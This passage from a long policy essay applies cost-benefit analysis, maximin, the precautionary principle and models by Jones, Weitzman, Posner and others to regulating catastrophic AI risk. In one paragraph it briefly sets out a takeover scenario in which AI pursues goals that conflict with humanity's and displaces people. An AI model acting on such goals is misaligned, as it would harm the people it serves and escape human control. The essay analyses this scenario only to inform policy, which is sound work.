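The answer also depends on how the analyst lists the outcomes. Suppose an AI system will do $15 billion of harm if it goes wrong and $10 billion of good if it doesn't. If the analyst gives each outcome a probability of 50%, the expected result is a loss of $2.5 billion. A colleague with the same information splits the good outcome into three, according to whether the system mainly helps medicine, industry or education. Each of the four outcomes now gets 25%, and the expected result is a gain of $3.75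 billion.

### Maximin and the precautionary principle

Under maximin, the regulator picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires no probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates this with two gambles. In one, you either win $100 or get shot. In the other, you either win $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second gamble looks much better.

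John Rawls, who used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to defend his principles for a just society, did not recommend it as a general rule. He thought it made most sense when three conditions hold together:

- nobody can give reliable probabilities;
- the person choosing cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes that one could hardly accept.

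In 2006 Gardiner based a precautionary principle on these conditions. He argued that when all three hold, society should take precautions against the worst case. He added that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise anyone could block a technology by inventing a catastrophe. But Sunstein observes that calling a threat unrealistic is a judgment about its probability.

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, counts more than 20 definitions of the precautionary principle. The best-known weak version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The strongest versions forbid an activity until science shows that it will do no damage, a standard that hardly any new technology could meet. Gardiner's principle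 lies between these extremes. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single rule captures what careful people do, and instead offers a handful of practices from navigation.

Economists objected to Rawls that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Suppose one option has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome, while the other is certain to have a bad but slightly less terrible outcome. Maximin requires choosing the second option, which seems absurd. Sunstein replies that this objection depends on knowing the probabilities, whereas maximin is meant for cases where nobody knows them.

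Sunstein himself objects that eliminating the worst case may impose high costs and risks, give up very large benefits, or create new dangers whose probabilities are also unknown. A society that faces many possible catastrophes could spend everything it has on eliminating one of them, and then have nothing left for an extremely bad hazard with a 90% chance of happening. He also warns that two past uses of maximin now look badly out of date. Gardiner thought that genetically modified crops met Rawls's conditions, and the philosopher Jon Elster had earlier applied similar reasoning to nuclear power.

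### Whether advanced AI meets the conditions

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, calls AI a prime example of a technology for which maximin is appropriate. Human extinction is clearly an outcome one could hardly accept, but it is less clear whether AI meets the other two conditions.

Tokson cites a survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. The best-known survey of this kind, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024, found that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave that answer, depending on the wording of the question, so "majority" fits only the top of the range. In any case, these estimates are a poor argument for maximin. If officials trust them, they have a rough probability and can compare expected losses in the usual way. A 10% chance of extinction would justify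 very expensive precautions without any special rule. If officials don't trust the estimates, they can't use the survey to establish that the risk is substantial.

It is even harder to argue that people should care little about the gains. Sunstein expects that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists what could go wrong if governments make the wrong decision about a proposed treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Wrongly refusing to sign could lead to human extinction, while a country that wrongly signs could lose economic, scientific, medical and military benefits, and fall behind countries that stay out of the treaty or break it. Falling behind a hostile country is also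 a danger with no known probability, so a halt has a frightening worst case too.

Rawls's conditions therefore fit some precautions better than others. A permanent halt gives up most of the benefits of advanced AI, while three months of testing before each release gives up only three months of them. If testing removes part of the danger of a catastrophe, Gardiner's principle easily supports it. The principle gives much less guidance on measures in between, such as a ten-year pause. Sunstein himself concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if some of those measures later prove excessive.

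### Weighing the best case against the worst

A regulator who follows maximin ignores the best case. Sunstein gives the example of a technology that might bring a net benefit of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, compared with a ban. Under maximin, the regulator must ban it to avoid a loss that is trivial next to the possible gain.

Farber prefers a rule called α-maxmin, which scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best cases. The worst case gets a weight α, between 0 and 1, and the best case gets 1 − α. When α is 1, the rule is the same as maximin. Another alternative is minimax regret. For each option, the analyst finds the most society could lose by choosing it instead of whatever would have turned out best, then picks the option with the smallest such loss.

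The table applies these rules to three technologies adapted from Sunstein's examples, with a ban counted as zero.

| Best net result | Worst net result | Maximin | Minimax regret | α-maxmin: ban if α is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +$2 billion | −$10 million | Ban | Allow | 99.5% |
| +$2 trillion | −$900 billion | Ban | Allow | 69% |
| +$900 million | −$900 billion | Ban | Ban | 0.1% |

Farber favors α-maxmin because it needs only simple arithmetic and leaves the choice between optimism and pessimism to elected or appointed officials, instead of hiding it in a technical model. In the table, however, α enters the calculation just as a probability of the worst case would. An official who can't defend a probability of 30% will find it hard to defend an α of 0.3, except as an open expression of caution. The rule also requires a value for the worst case, which is a serious problem when that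 case is human extinction.

Farber also recommends Robust Decision Making, a method from the research organisation RAND. Analysts run computer models of a policy under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, revise it and run the models again. The table for the dosing rule was a very small version of this. Under every assumption in the table, testing the four riskiest products did better than testing all 12. The method requires a model that people trust across all the assumptions, and nobody has one for an AI catastrophe.

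### Paying to find out more

A regulator can also try to learn more before deciding. Circular A-4 lists deferral as an option and warns that delay has costs too.

Waiting is often easier to justify than a ban. Suppose an AI system will bring $1 billion of benefits over its life if it is safe and do $3 billion of harm if it isn't, and that nobody can undo its release. A ban is better than immediate release only if the chance of harm is above 25%. A one-year delay that reveals whether the system is safe, and costs $100 million in lost benefits, is better than immediate release if that chance is above about 3%. A regulator who can't tell whether the chance is 5% or 40% should therefore wait. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), an earlier article by Sunstein, compares such a precaution to buying a financial option. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely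 it is, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later.

The example assumes that a year is long enough to learn the truth. Sunstein notes that in practice regulators can rarely calculate the value of waiting, because they lack the information they are waiting for. Kaivanto's model compares the expected cost of wrongly blocking a technology with the expected cost of wrongly allowing it. The regulator should act at once if one cost is much larger than the other, and wait and monitor if they are closer. But if the available science can't distinguish safe technologies from dangerous ones at all, waiting is never the best choice in the model.

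The decision also depends on how society learns about the risks. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) contrasts two earlier economic models. In Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's model, society learns about the risk of disaster simply as time passes, which is a reason to delay. In Joshua Gans's model, society learns by using AI, which can be a reason to adopt it faster, provided society can reverse the decision.

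### Testing on a few users before full release

In Guerreiro and colleagues' own model, people can use a technology while its developer waits to learn how harmful it is. The technology is an AI system that may harm people who don't use it, and the harm grows with the number of users. In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or only to a sample. A larger sample is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. In the second period, the developer either releases it to everyone or withdraws it. The developer is more optimistic about the harm than the regulator, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic the developer is.

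A hypothetical example shows why charging for harm goes wrong here. A million households would each pay $100 for the system. The regulator expects each user to cause $200 of harm to other people, but the developer expects only $50.

Suppose first that the developer must pay for harm after it happens. It earns $100 per user and expects to pay $50, so it releases the system to everyone immediately. By the regulator's estimate, society loses $100 million. If the developer had shared the regulator's estimate, making it pay for the harm would have led to the right decision.

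Suppose the regulator charges the developer in advance for the expected harm of $200 per user. Immediate full release would no longer be profitable, but the developer would still run too large a test. Suppose also that a test on n users has a √(n/10,000) chance of giving a clear result, so a test on 10,000 users is certain to give one. The regulator thinks there is a 2% chance that a clear result would show the system to be much safer than expected, which would make releasing it to everyone worth $50 million. Each test user costs society an expected $100, which is $200 of harm minus $100 of benefit.

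The best test then has 2,500 users. It has a 50% chance of a clear result, so its expected value is 50% × 2% × $50 million, or $500,000, and it costs $250,000. But the developer would keep the $50 million after tax, and it prefers to test on 10,000 users if it thinks the chance of good news is 4% or more. By the regulator's estimate, that test costs $1 million and has an expected value of $1 million, so society gains nothing from it. A tax adjusted to each developer's beliefs would solve the problem, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

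Guerreiro and colleagues show that a limit on the number of users achieves the best outcome. If expected benefits exceed expected harm, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise, it caps the first release at the best test size, 2,500 users in the example, and uses the result to decide between full release and withdrawal. An optimistic developer always wants a larger test than the cap allows, so it tests on as many users as it can. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

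This result depends on strong assumptions. The model measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so if a regulator exaggerates the harm and blocks good systems, that counts as a success. It also assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users, so that a test on 2,500 of a million households does one four-hundredth of the harm of a full release. That is reasonable for misinformation but not for bioweapons, where one user could be enough. Finally, it assumes that someone can withdraw the system after the test. If nobody can, the regulator in the model has to approve or forbid the system at the start. A developer that publishes an AI system's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't take them back from people who have copied them.

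Some regulators already use staged release. In 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "regulatory sandboxes", which let firms try new products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have adopted the approach. Guerreiro and colleagues also point to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted the release of its AI system Claude Mythos in April 2026 to learn about its risks before wider deployment. Their model predicts that some developers will stage releases voluntarily when they expect to suffer part of the harm themselves, but will test on more people than is best for society.

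### Whether to regulate harms that nobody can measure

Farber argues that an analysis that leaves out a danger because its probability is unknown may leave out the most important thing about a technology. He wants agencies to write out scenarios, including the worst plausible one, and to explain how they weighed them, though he admits that experts don't agree on a method.

Tokson adds that governments have long acted on climate change and pandemics using rough estimates. He is answering the computer scientists behind the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, who argue that human extinction by AI is too unlike anything in the past for anyone to estimate its probability. They also think the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. He also argues that the danger breaks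 down into steps that do have precedents: developers build AI more capable than humans, its goals conflict with ours, and it displaces us as humans have displaced other species. An analyst can then estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities.

Multiplying the probabilities can produce a very wide range. If each of the three steps has a chance of between 10% and 90%, the chance of all three is between 0.1% and 73%. Even a range this wide is enough to justify a cheap precaution. A precaution that costs $100 million and would prevent a loss of $900 billion breaks even at a probability of about 0.01%, well below the bottom of the range.

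*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), a report from the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), argues against regulating unknown harms in advance. Current AI rules rely on risk management, which assumes that developers can foresee what might go wrong. With generative AI they often can't, so these rules can't prevent unexpected harms but may still discourage innovation. AEI considers some harm inevitable while society learns, and recommends rules for specific uses, redress for victims and insurance.

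This is a good argument against requiring developers to list every danger and show that they have controlled it. It is much weaker against precautions that don't depend on a list, such as releasing a system to a few users first or keeping the ability to shut it down. Redress also requires that the victims survive and that somebody can pay them.

Carpenter and colleagues propose making the list longer. One team would write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters, working independently, would estimate the likelihood and cost of each. US insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A government questionnaire asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues think the exercise could also reduce exaggerated fears, because spelling out every step of a story may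 show that it is implausible. But underwriters would have few past AI claims to work from, so their first estimates would be little better than informed guesses.

Any list of outcomes will still omit some. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, represent all the omitted outcomes as a single unlabelled possibility and propose setting limits on how good or bad each option could be if one of them occurred. For example, a regulator might be confident that an unforeseen failure of a customer-service system could cost at most $1 billion during a small trial, but up to $400 billion after a full release. If the trial delays only $50 million of benefits, the regulator may be able to choose it without knowing anything else about the failure.

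## Putting a value on preventing catastrophe

Regulators use the value of a statistical life to price small risks, and some economists have also applied it to the chance that AI kills everyone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at a round $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US gross domestic product (GDP) per head, about $85,000. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, people can spread the payment over that time, and Jones estimates that they would pay roughly 5% to 10% of their income each year.

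Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. The disease killed about 0.3% of people, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so a similar effort might be worthwhile. Jones admits the comparison is loose, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier model by Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, society would have paid 28% of a year's GDP to avoid a death rate of 0.44%.

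The $100,000 is also the value of removing the whole risk, and nobody knows how much of the risk from AI a given sum would remove. During the pandemic, by contrast, people knew that staying at home would help.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones's model adds this missing step. Society has an income y and spends x of it on reducing the risk, which leaves y − x to consume. At the end of a period of several years, humanity either dies out or survives. Society chooses the x that maximises

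u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV

Here u is the well-being people get from consumption, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, V is the value of the life that survivors have left, and β discounts that value because it comes later. Spending lowers the risk according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how quickly money removes it.

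In the main case, the chance of extinction without any spending, δ₀, is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and each year's worth of GDP spent halves the removable risk that remains. The period lasts ten years, and an average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year. Over the decade this totals about 1.6 years of GDP, which removes two-thirds of the removable risk and lowers the chance of extinction to 0.67%.

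| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Extinction risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |

The best amount to spend can also be zero. This happens if the risk is only 0.1%, or if spending is five times less effective than in the main case, because even the first dollar then buys safety worth less than a dollar.

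Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of them and zero in 33.1%. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is far above current spending. One percent of US GDP is now more than $310 billion a year.

The 8.1% figure is an average across runs, each of which gives the best budget for a government that knows the true risk and how well spending works. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing either, and the best single budget need not equal the average. Jones also chose the ranges himself, and nobody has measured how much extinction risk spending a year of GDP would remove. The simulations provide a good case against spending almost nothing, but they can't be used to choose between spending 1% and 15%.

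### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023) had earlier asked, in *The A.I. Dilemma*, whether society should use a dangerous AI at all. In the simpler of the paper's two models, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. A year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption in the United States today. Using the AI for another year therefore brings an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, against a gain of 10%. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and they should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches ten.

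How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that society should use the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, despite a 33% chance of extinction over that period.

Logarithmic utility has a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, but economists often assume a higher one. At a coefficient of 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the one before, and society should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of about 4%. At a coefficient of 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of about 2%. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the expected loss from using the AI in the first year is worth 12% of consumption and the gain only 10%, so society should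 never start, even with logarithmic utility.

In the second model, society takes the whole risk at once, and AI may also make people live longer. The table shows the largest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting. In the last column, AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
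|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unlimited wealth is worth little in the lower rows because well-being has a ceiling. At a coefficient of 2, if today's well-being is 6, no amount of money can raise it above 7. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring people close to 7 anyway, and in discounted terms it delivers half of the possible gain. Unlimited wealth adds only the other half, which is one-fourteenth of the maximum of 7, so a risk above 7.1% isn't worth taking.

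Longer life has no such ceiling, because someone who weighs the risk of dying in an AI disaster against the chance of escaping cancer is comparing one risk of death with another. The last column is therefore the best argument for accepting a large risk, but the argument depends on AI actually doubling life expectancy. The comparison is also between using the AI now and never using it. Jones notes that waiting may be better if safety research can lower the risk in the meantime, and a society that waits could still have the longer lives later.

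### Catastrophe policy without the distant future

Longtermist philosophers argue that preventing extinction matters above all because of the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think this argument is unsuitable as a basis for policy in a democracy, because it implies that a government should impose almost any burden on living people to lower the risk slightly, and voters would reject that. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on prevention, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

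Their example is a ten-year package of US measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing at most $400 billion. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package lowers each American's chance of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
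2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, discounting at 7% reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures. With the department's central value of a life, a 3% discount rate and a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

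The 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk is a judgement. They defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. With their other cautious figures, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 points. They put the total risk at about 1.85% per decade, so the package has to remove only about a thirtieth of the risk to break even. If the true risk is ten times smaller, it has to remove about a third, which is much harder to believe.

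However, most of the package has a better defence. Measures against pandemics make up about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised spending. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than those measures cost each year. This argument doesn't require an estimate of any unprecedented event, but it also doesn't support the spending on AI.

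### Weitzman's dismal theorem

All these calculations assume that the expected loss is finite. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that it may not be. His "dismal theorem" concerns how fast the probability of a disaster falls, compared with how fast the harm rises, as disasters get worse.

Suppose well-being is −1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. This corresponds to a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. If consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, well-being drops from −1 to −10, a loss of 9. If it falls to a hundredth, the loss is 99, and if it falls to a thousandth, the loss is 999.

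Now suppose the three disasters have probabilities of 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001%, and that worse ones continue the pattern. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives 0.09, 0.0099 and 0.000999, and the whole series sums to about 0.1. If the probabilities are instead 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, the products are 0.09, 0.099 and 0.0999. Each worse disaster adds almost 0.1 more, so the total grows without limit. Statisticians say that a distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly, as it does in the second case.

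Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid because people have to estimate from limited data how variable the world is. If economic shocks follow a bell curve and everyone knows its width, extreme shocks are so rare that they hardly matter. In practice, the width is an estimate and might be too small. An analyst who allows for every width that fits the data gets a curve with fatter tails. More data reduce the problem but never remove it, because extreme events rarely appear in the data.

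In Weitzman's model, the fat tail applies to the logarithm of consumption, so as shocks get larger, consumption eventually shrinks faster than their probability. Doubling the size of an extreme shock divides its probability by roughly a fixed number, such as 32. But it also squares the fraction of consumption that remains, so a shock that cuts consumption to a tenth cuts it to a hundredth when doubled, to a ten-thousandth when doubled again, and then to a hundred-millionth. Strictly, the theorem concerns how much consumption people should give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. That amount becomes infinite, however much data they have.

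Weitzman gets a finite answer by assuming that consumption can't fall below some floor. He derives the floor from a figure for civilisation as a whole that is analogous to the value of a statistical life. If that figure is 100 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's level, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. But the answer depends on this figure, which nobody knows, and rises without limit as the figure rises.

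The economist William Nordhaus, whose work on climate change used conventional cost-benefit analysis, replied in several papers. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) first objects to the assumption that losing all consumption is infinitely bad, since nobody behaves as if it were. The assumption implies that the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in a number with a million zeros.

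Nordhaus also doubts that the tails are fat enough. He looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Large falls were common, but their frequency dropped so quickly with size that the expected loss would be infinite only with a risk-aversion coefficient of at least 4, higher than economists normally observe. Weitzman had roughly estimated a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C. Nordhaus argued that Weitzman had averaged the extremes of separate studies incorrectly, and that ice-core records limit the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to about 12°C.

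Nordhaus's evidence on output is weak for the worst cases. Every country in the data survived, usually while others could still trade with it or send aid, so the data can't show how likely a disaster is to strike every country at once. He concludes only that nobody has yet found a risk that meets the theorem's conditions, and names asteroids and "robotic enslavement" among the risks worth watching.

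His point about policy is more useful to a regulator, who needs to know how much of the expected loss a particular measure would prevent. The theorem is only about the size of that loss. If no policy could stop the very largest asteroids, the damage they would do, however great, makes no difference to the choice of policy.

### The particle collider

In *Catastrophe* (2004), the judge and law professor Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to a particle collider that began running at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, explains the fear that colliding atomic nuclei might create a "strangelet", a lump of unusual matter that converts ordinary matter it touches into more of itself. If the strangelet were stable and negatively charged, which physicists consider very unlikely, it could keep converting matter until the Earth was a ball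 about 100 metres across.

Posner valued the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, a figure that Mises Daily, a libertarian publication, mocked as absurd. He assumed a 1 in 10 million chance each year of an accident that would cause it. The expected cost is therefore $60 million a year. In lives, the expected loss is 600 a year, based on the world population of 6 billion at the time.

Before the collider started, scientists at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European physics laboratory, calculated upper limits on the probability of a catastrophe. They reasoned that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. The table multiplies each limit by $600 trillion and, separately, by 6 billion people.

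| Yearly probability | Source | Expected deaths a year | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | Brookhaven, alternative assumptions | 120,000 | $12 billion |
| 1 in 500,000 | Brookhaven, main limit | 12,000 | $1.2 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | Posner | 600 | $60 million |
| 1 in 500 million | CERN | 12 | $1.2 million |
| 1 in 500 billion | Brookhaven, alternative assumptions | 0.012 | $1,200 |

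If the collider's discoveries were worth $100 million a year more than it costs to run, it would pass a cost-benefit test easily at the CERN limit, pass narrowly at Posner's figure and fail badly at Brookhaven's main limit. Posner's $600 trillion price for extinction is also a guess, and it comes to only $100,000 for each person then alive. If each life were valued at $10 million, every cost in the table would be 100 times larger, and the collider would fail even at the CERN limit.

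The CERN team's limit of 1 in 500 million a year comes to 2 in 100 million over ten years of running, which the team found reassuring. The physicist Adrian Kent (2002) objected that such limits stop being reassuring when stated as expected deaths. With 6 billion people, this limit allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and few governments would approve an experiment they expected to kill 120 people.

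Physicists at Harvard told The Harvard Crimson that the danger was effectively zero, and one of them, Gary Feldman, said the risk was too close to zero for this sort of analysis to help. The Moon's survival sets only an upper limit on the risk. The main argument for safety was theoretical, and if the theory is right, the probability is far below anything in the table. The risk estimate therefore depends on the chance that the theory is wrong, which nobody can estimate from the Moon's survival.

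Healy (2004) points out in *Invading the Moon* that Posner concedes that pricing very unlikely disasters is essentially arbitrary. Parson agrees with Posner that such risks deserve more attention, but thinks Posner's conclusions come from separate arguments about each risk and depend little on the method he applies to all of them.

Governments don't apply a consistent standard either. Johnson (2016) notes in *Agencies and Science Experiment Risk* that US regulators often act when a private company's activity has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. The Department of Energy started its own collider even though some of the official upper limits on the chance of killing everyone were higher than that.

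### Large risks and deaths that happen together

The value of a statistical life is estimated mostly from jobs with an extra risk of death of around 1 in 10,000. Scaling it up to larger risks can give a figure that is too low or too high. At $10 million a life, a one-in-six chance of death would be valued at about $1.7 million. Posner observed that most people would want far more, perhaps billions, to play Russian roulette. But few people could pay $1.7 million to avoid being forced to play.

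A government that taxes people to make them safer is in the second position, so simple multiplication probably overstates what those people would pay. Jones's spending model allows for this by making each dollar given up hurt more than the last. That is partly why the best share of GDP to spend in his main case is 15.8%, rather than the 40% from his rough approximation. The problem is smaller for Shulman and Thornley, because their package lowers each person's risk by about 5.5 in 10,000, which is fairly close to the risks in the wage studies.

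Spending to prevent one catastrophe also leaves less money for preventing others. If five dangers each seemed to justify spending 15% of GDP, paying for all of them would leave a quarter of GDP for everything else. In a summary of research on this problem, the American Economic Association says governments should consider all the potential catastrophes at once, which cost-benefit analyses typically don't do.

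Standard methods also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. They are equal for a selfish individual, who has a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones accepts that many people think extinction is worse, and that counting this would lower the risk society should accept. Surveys suggest that some people do hold this view, but that their answers shift easily. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills almost everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences.

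### Future people and distant harms

If Jones's spending model includes just one future generation, equal in size to today's population, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Including every possible future generation would make almost any sacrifice worthwhile, a result Shulman and Thornley want to avoid. They propose valuing future people only at what living citizens are willing to pay on their behalf. If each American would give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild after a disaster. This approach is politically realistic, but it means future people matter only if voters care about them.

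Caring more about the future can either lower or raise the risk of extinction from AI that people should accept. In Jones's growth model with unlimited wealth and a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, discounting less raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because longer lives mean more people alive at any time. If AI doubles everyone's lifespan, the population eventually doubles, and someone who simply adds up everyone's well-being would accept a 50% chance of extinction to achieve that. Many people will see this as a reason to doubt that well-being should be added up this way.

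For harms centuries away, the discount rate can matter more than anything else in the calculation. A loss of $1 trillion in 200 years has a present value of $137 billion at 1% and $2.7 billion at 3%. At 7% it is $1.3 million, so an agency using that rate would refuse to spend $2 million today to prevent the loss.

The usual reasons for discounting are weaker over centuries. One is that invested money grows, but someone would have to keep it invested for 200 years and then use it to compensate the victims. Another is that economists expect future people to be richer. Neither works well for extinction, which leaves nobody to compensate or to be richer. Some philosophers and economists also reject impatience as a reason, because a person's impatience about their own life doesn't make a death in 2226 less bad than one today.

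Uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to use a low one. If 1% and 7% are equally likely to be right, the average present value of the $1 trillion loss is about $68 billion. The single rate that gives the same value is about 1.35%, well below the 4% midpoint. At 7% the present value is close to zero, so the average depends almost entirely on the 1% case. This is a standard argument for using lower rates for more distant effects, as the withdrawn 2023 version of Circular A-4 did.

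Discounting matters much less for a danger in the next decade. Raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% cuts the value of a benefit ten years away by about a third, while Jones's results double or fall to zero depending on the probability of extinction.

### Relying on experts who disagree

Shulman and Thornley take their total risk from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe over a century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. They cite other estimates that broadly agree, including a survey of AI researchers with a median of 5% for extinction or something similar. But they acknowledge that in an earlier survey, researchers' answers changed implausibly when the questions were slightly reworded. Published estimates may also over-represent people who are worried, because those who think a danger is negligible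 seldom spend years estimating it.

The result can depend on how an analyst combines experts' estimates. Suppose nine experts put the chance of extinction at 0.01% and a tenth puts it at 10%. The average is about 1%, and the recommended spending in Jones's main case would then be 15.8% of GDP. The median is 0.01%, and the recommended spending would be zero. Using the average lets the tenth expert largely determine the spending, while using the median ignores that expert even if they know something the others don't.

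The disagreement matters less when the measure is cheap. The work on AI safety and governance in Shulman and Thornley's package would cost up to $10 billion over the decade. With their cautious figures for the value of a life and the discount rate, the spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 0.01% could still support it if they thought it would remove about a sixth of that risk.

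## Choosing between liability, taxes and rules set in advance

A government that has decided roughly how much safety it wants still has to get firms to provide it. It can let victims sue, tax the dangerous activity, or set rules in advance, such as testing, licensing or disclosure requirements, which firms must follow whether or not any harm has occurred.

### Shavell's four tests

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which appeared in a law journal in 1984, gives four tests for choosing between liability and rules:

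- Who knows more about the risk? If the firm does, liability makes use of that knowledge, because the firm chooses its own precautions. If the regulator does, a rule works better.
- Can the injurer pay? A firm with $10 million can lose only $10 million in court, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent a harm of $100 million. A rule binds it however poor it is.
- Would the injurer escape suit, like the coal plants discussed earlier? An inspector doesn't need a victim to sue.
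- What does each system cost to run? Courts work only after someone has suffered harm, and most cases settle. Inspectors have to visit every firm, including those that would never have hurt anybody.

Liability can cost less to run than inspection when injuries are rare. Suppose 1,000 workshops use a dangerous solvent and inspecting each one costs $5,000 a year, or $5 million in total. If the solvent injures ten people a year and each lawsuit costs the two sides $100,000 combined, the lawsuits cost $1 million a year. If it injures 100, they cost $10 million and inspection is cheaper.

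The table gives rough answers for four dangers.

| | Car accidents | Carbon emissions | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | Drivers | Scientists know the harm, firms know the cost of cuts | Regulators know a great deal | Developers, but nobody knows enough |
| Can the injurer pay? | Usually, through insurance | Mostly, for its own share | Not for the worst accidents | Not for the worst outcomes |
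| Would it escape suit? | Seldom | Nearly always | Seldom for a large leak, often for a single cancer | Often, if a criminal misused the system |
| What is cheap to run? | Lawsuits after crashes | A tax on fuel | Inspecting a few dozen sites | Inspecting a few firms, given enough experts |
| Main tool | Liability | Tax | Rules set in advance | Disputed |

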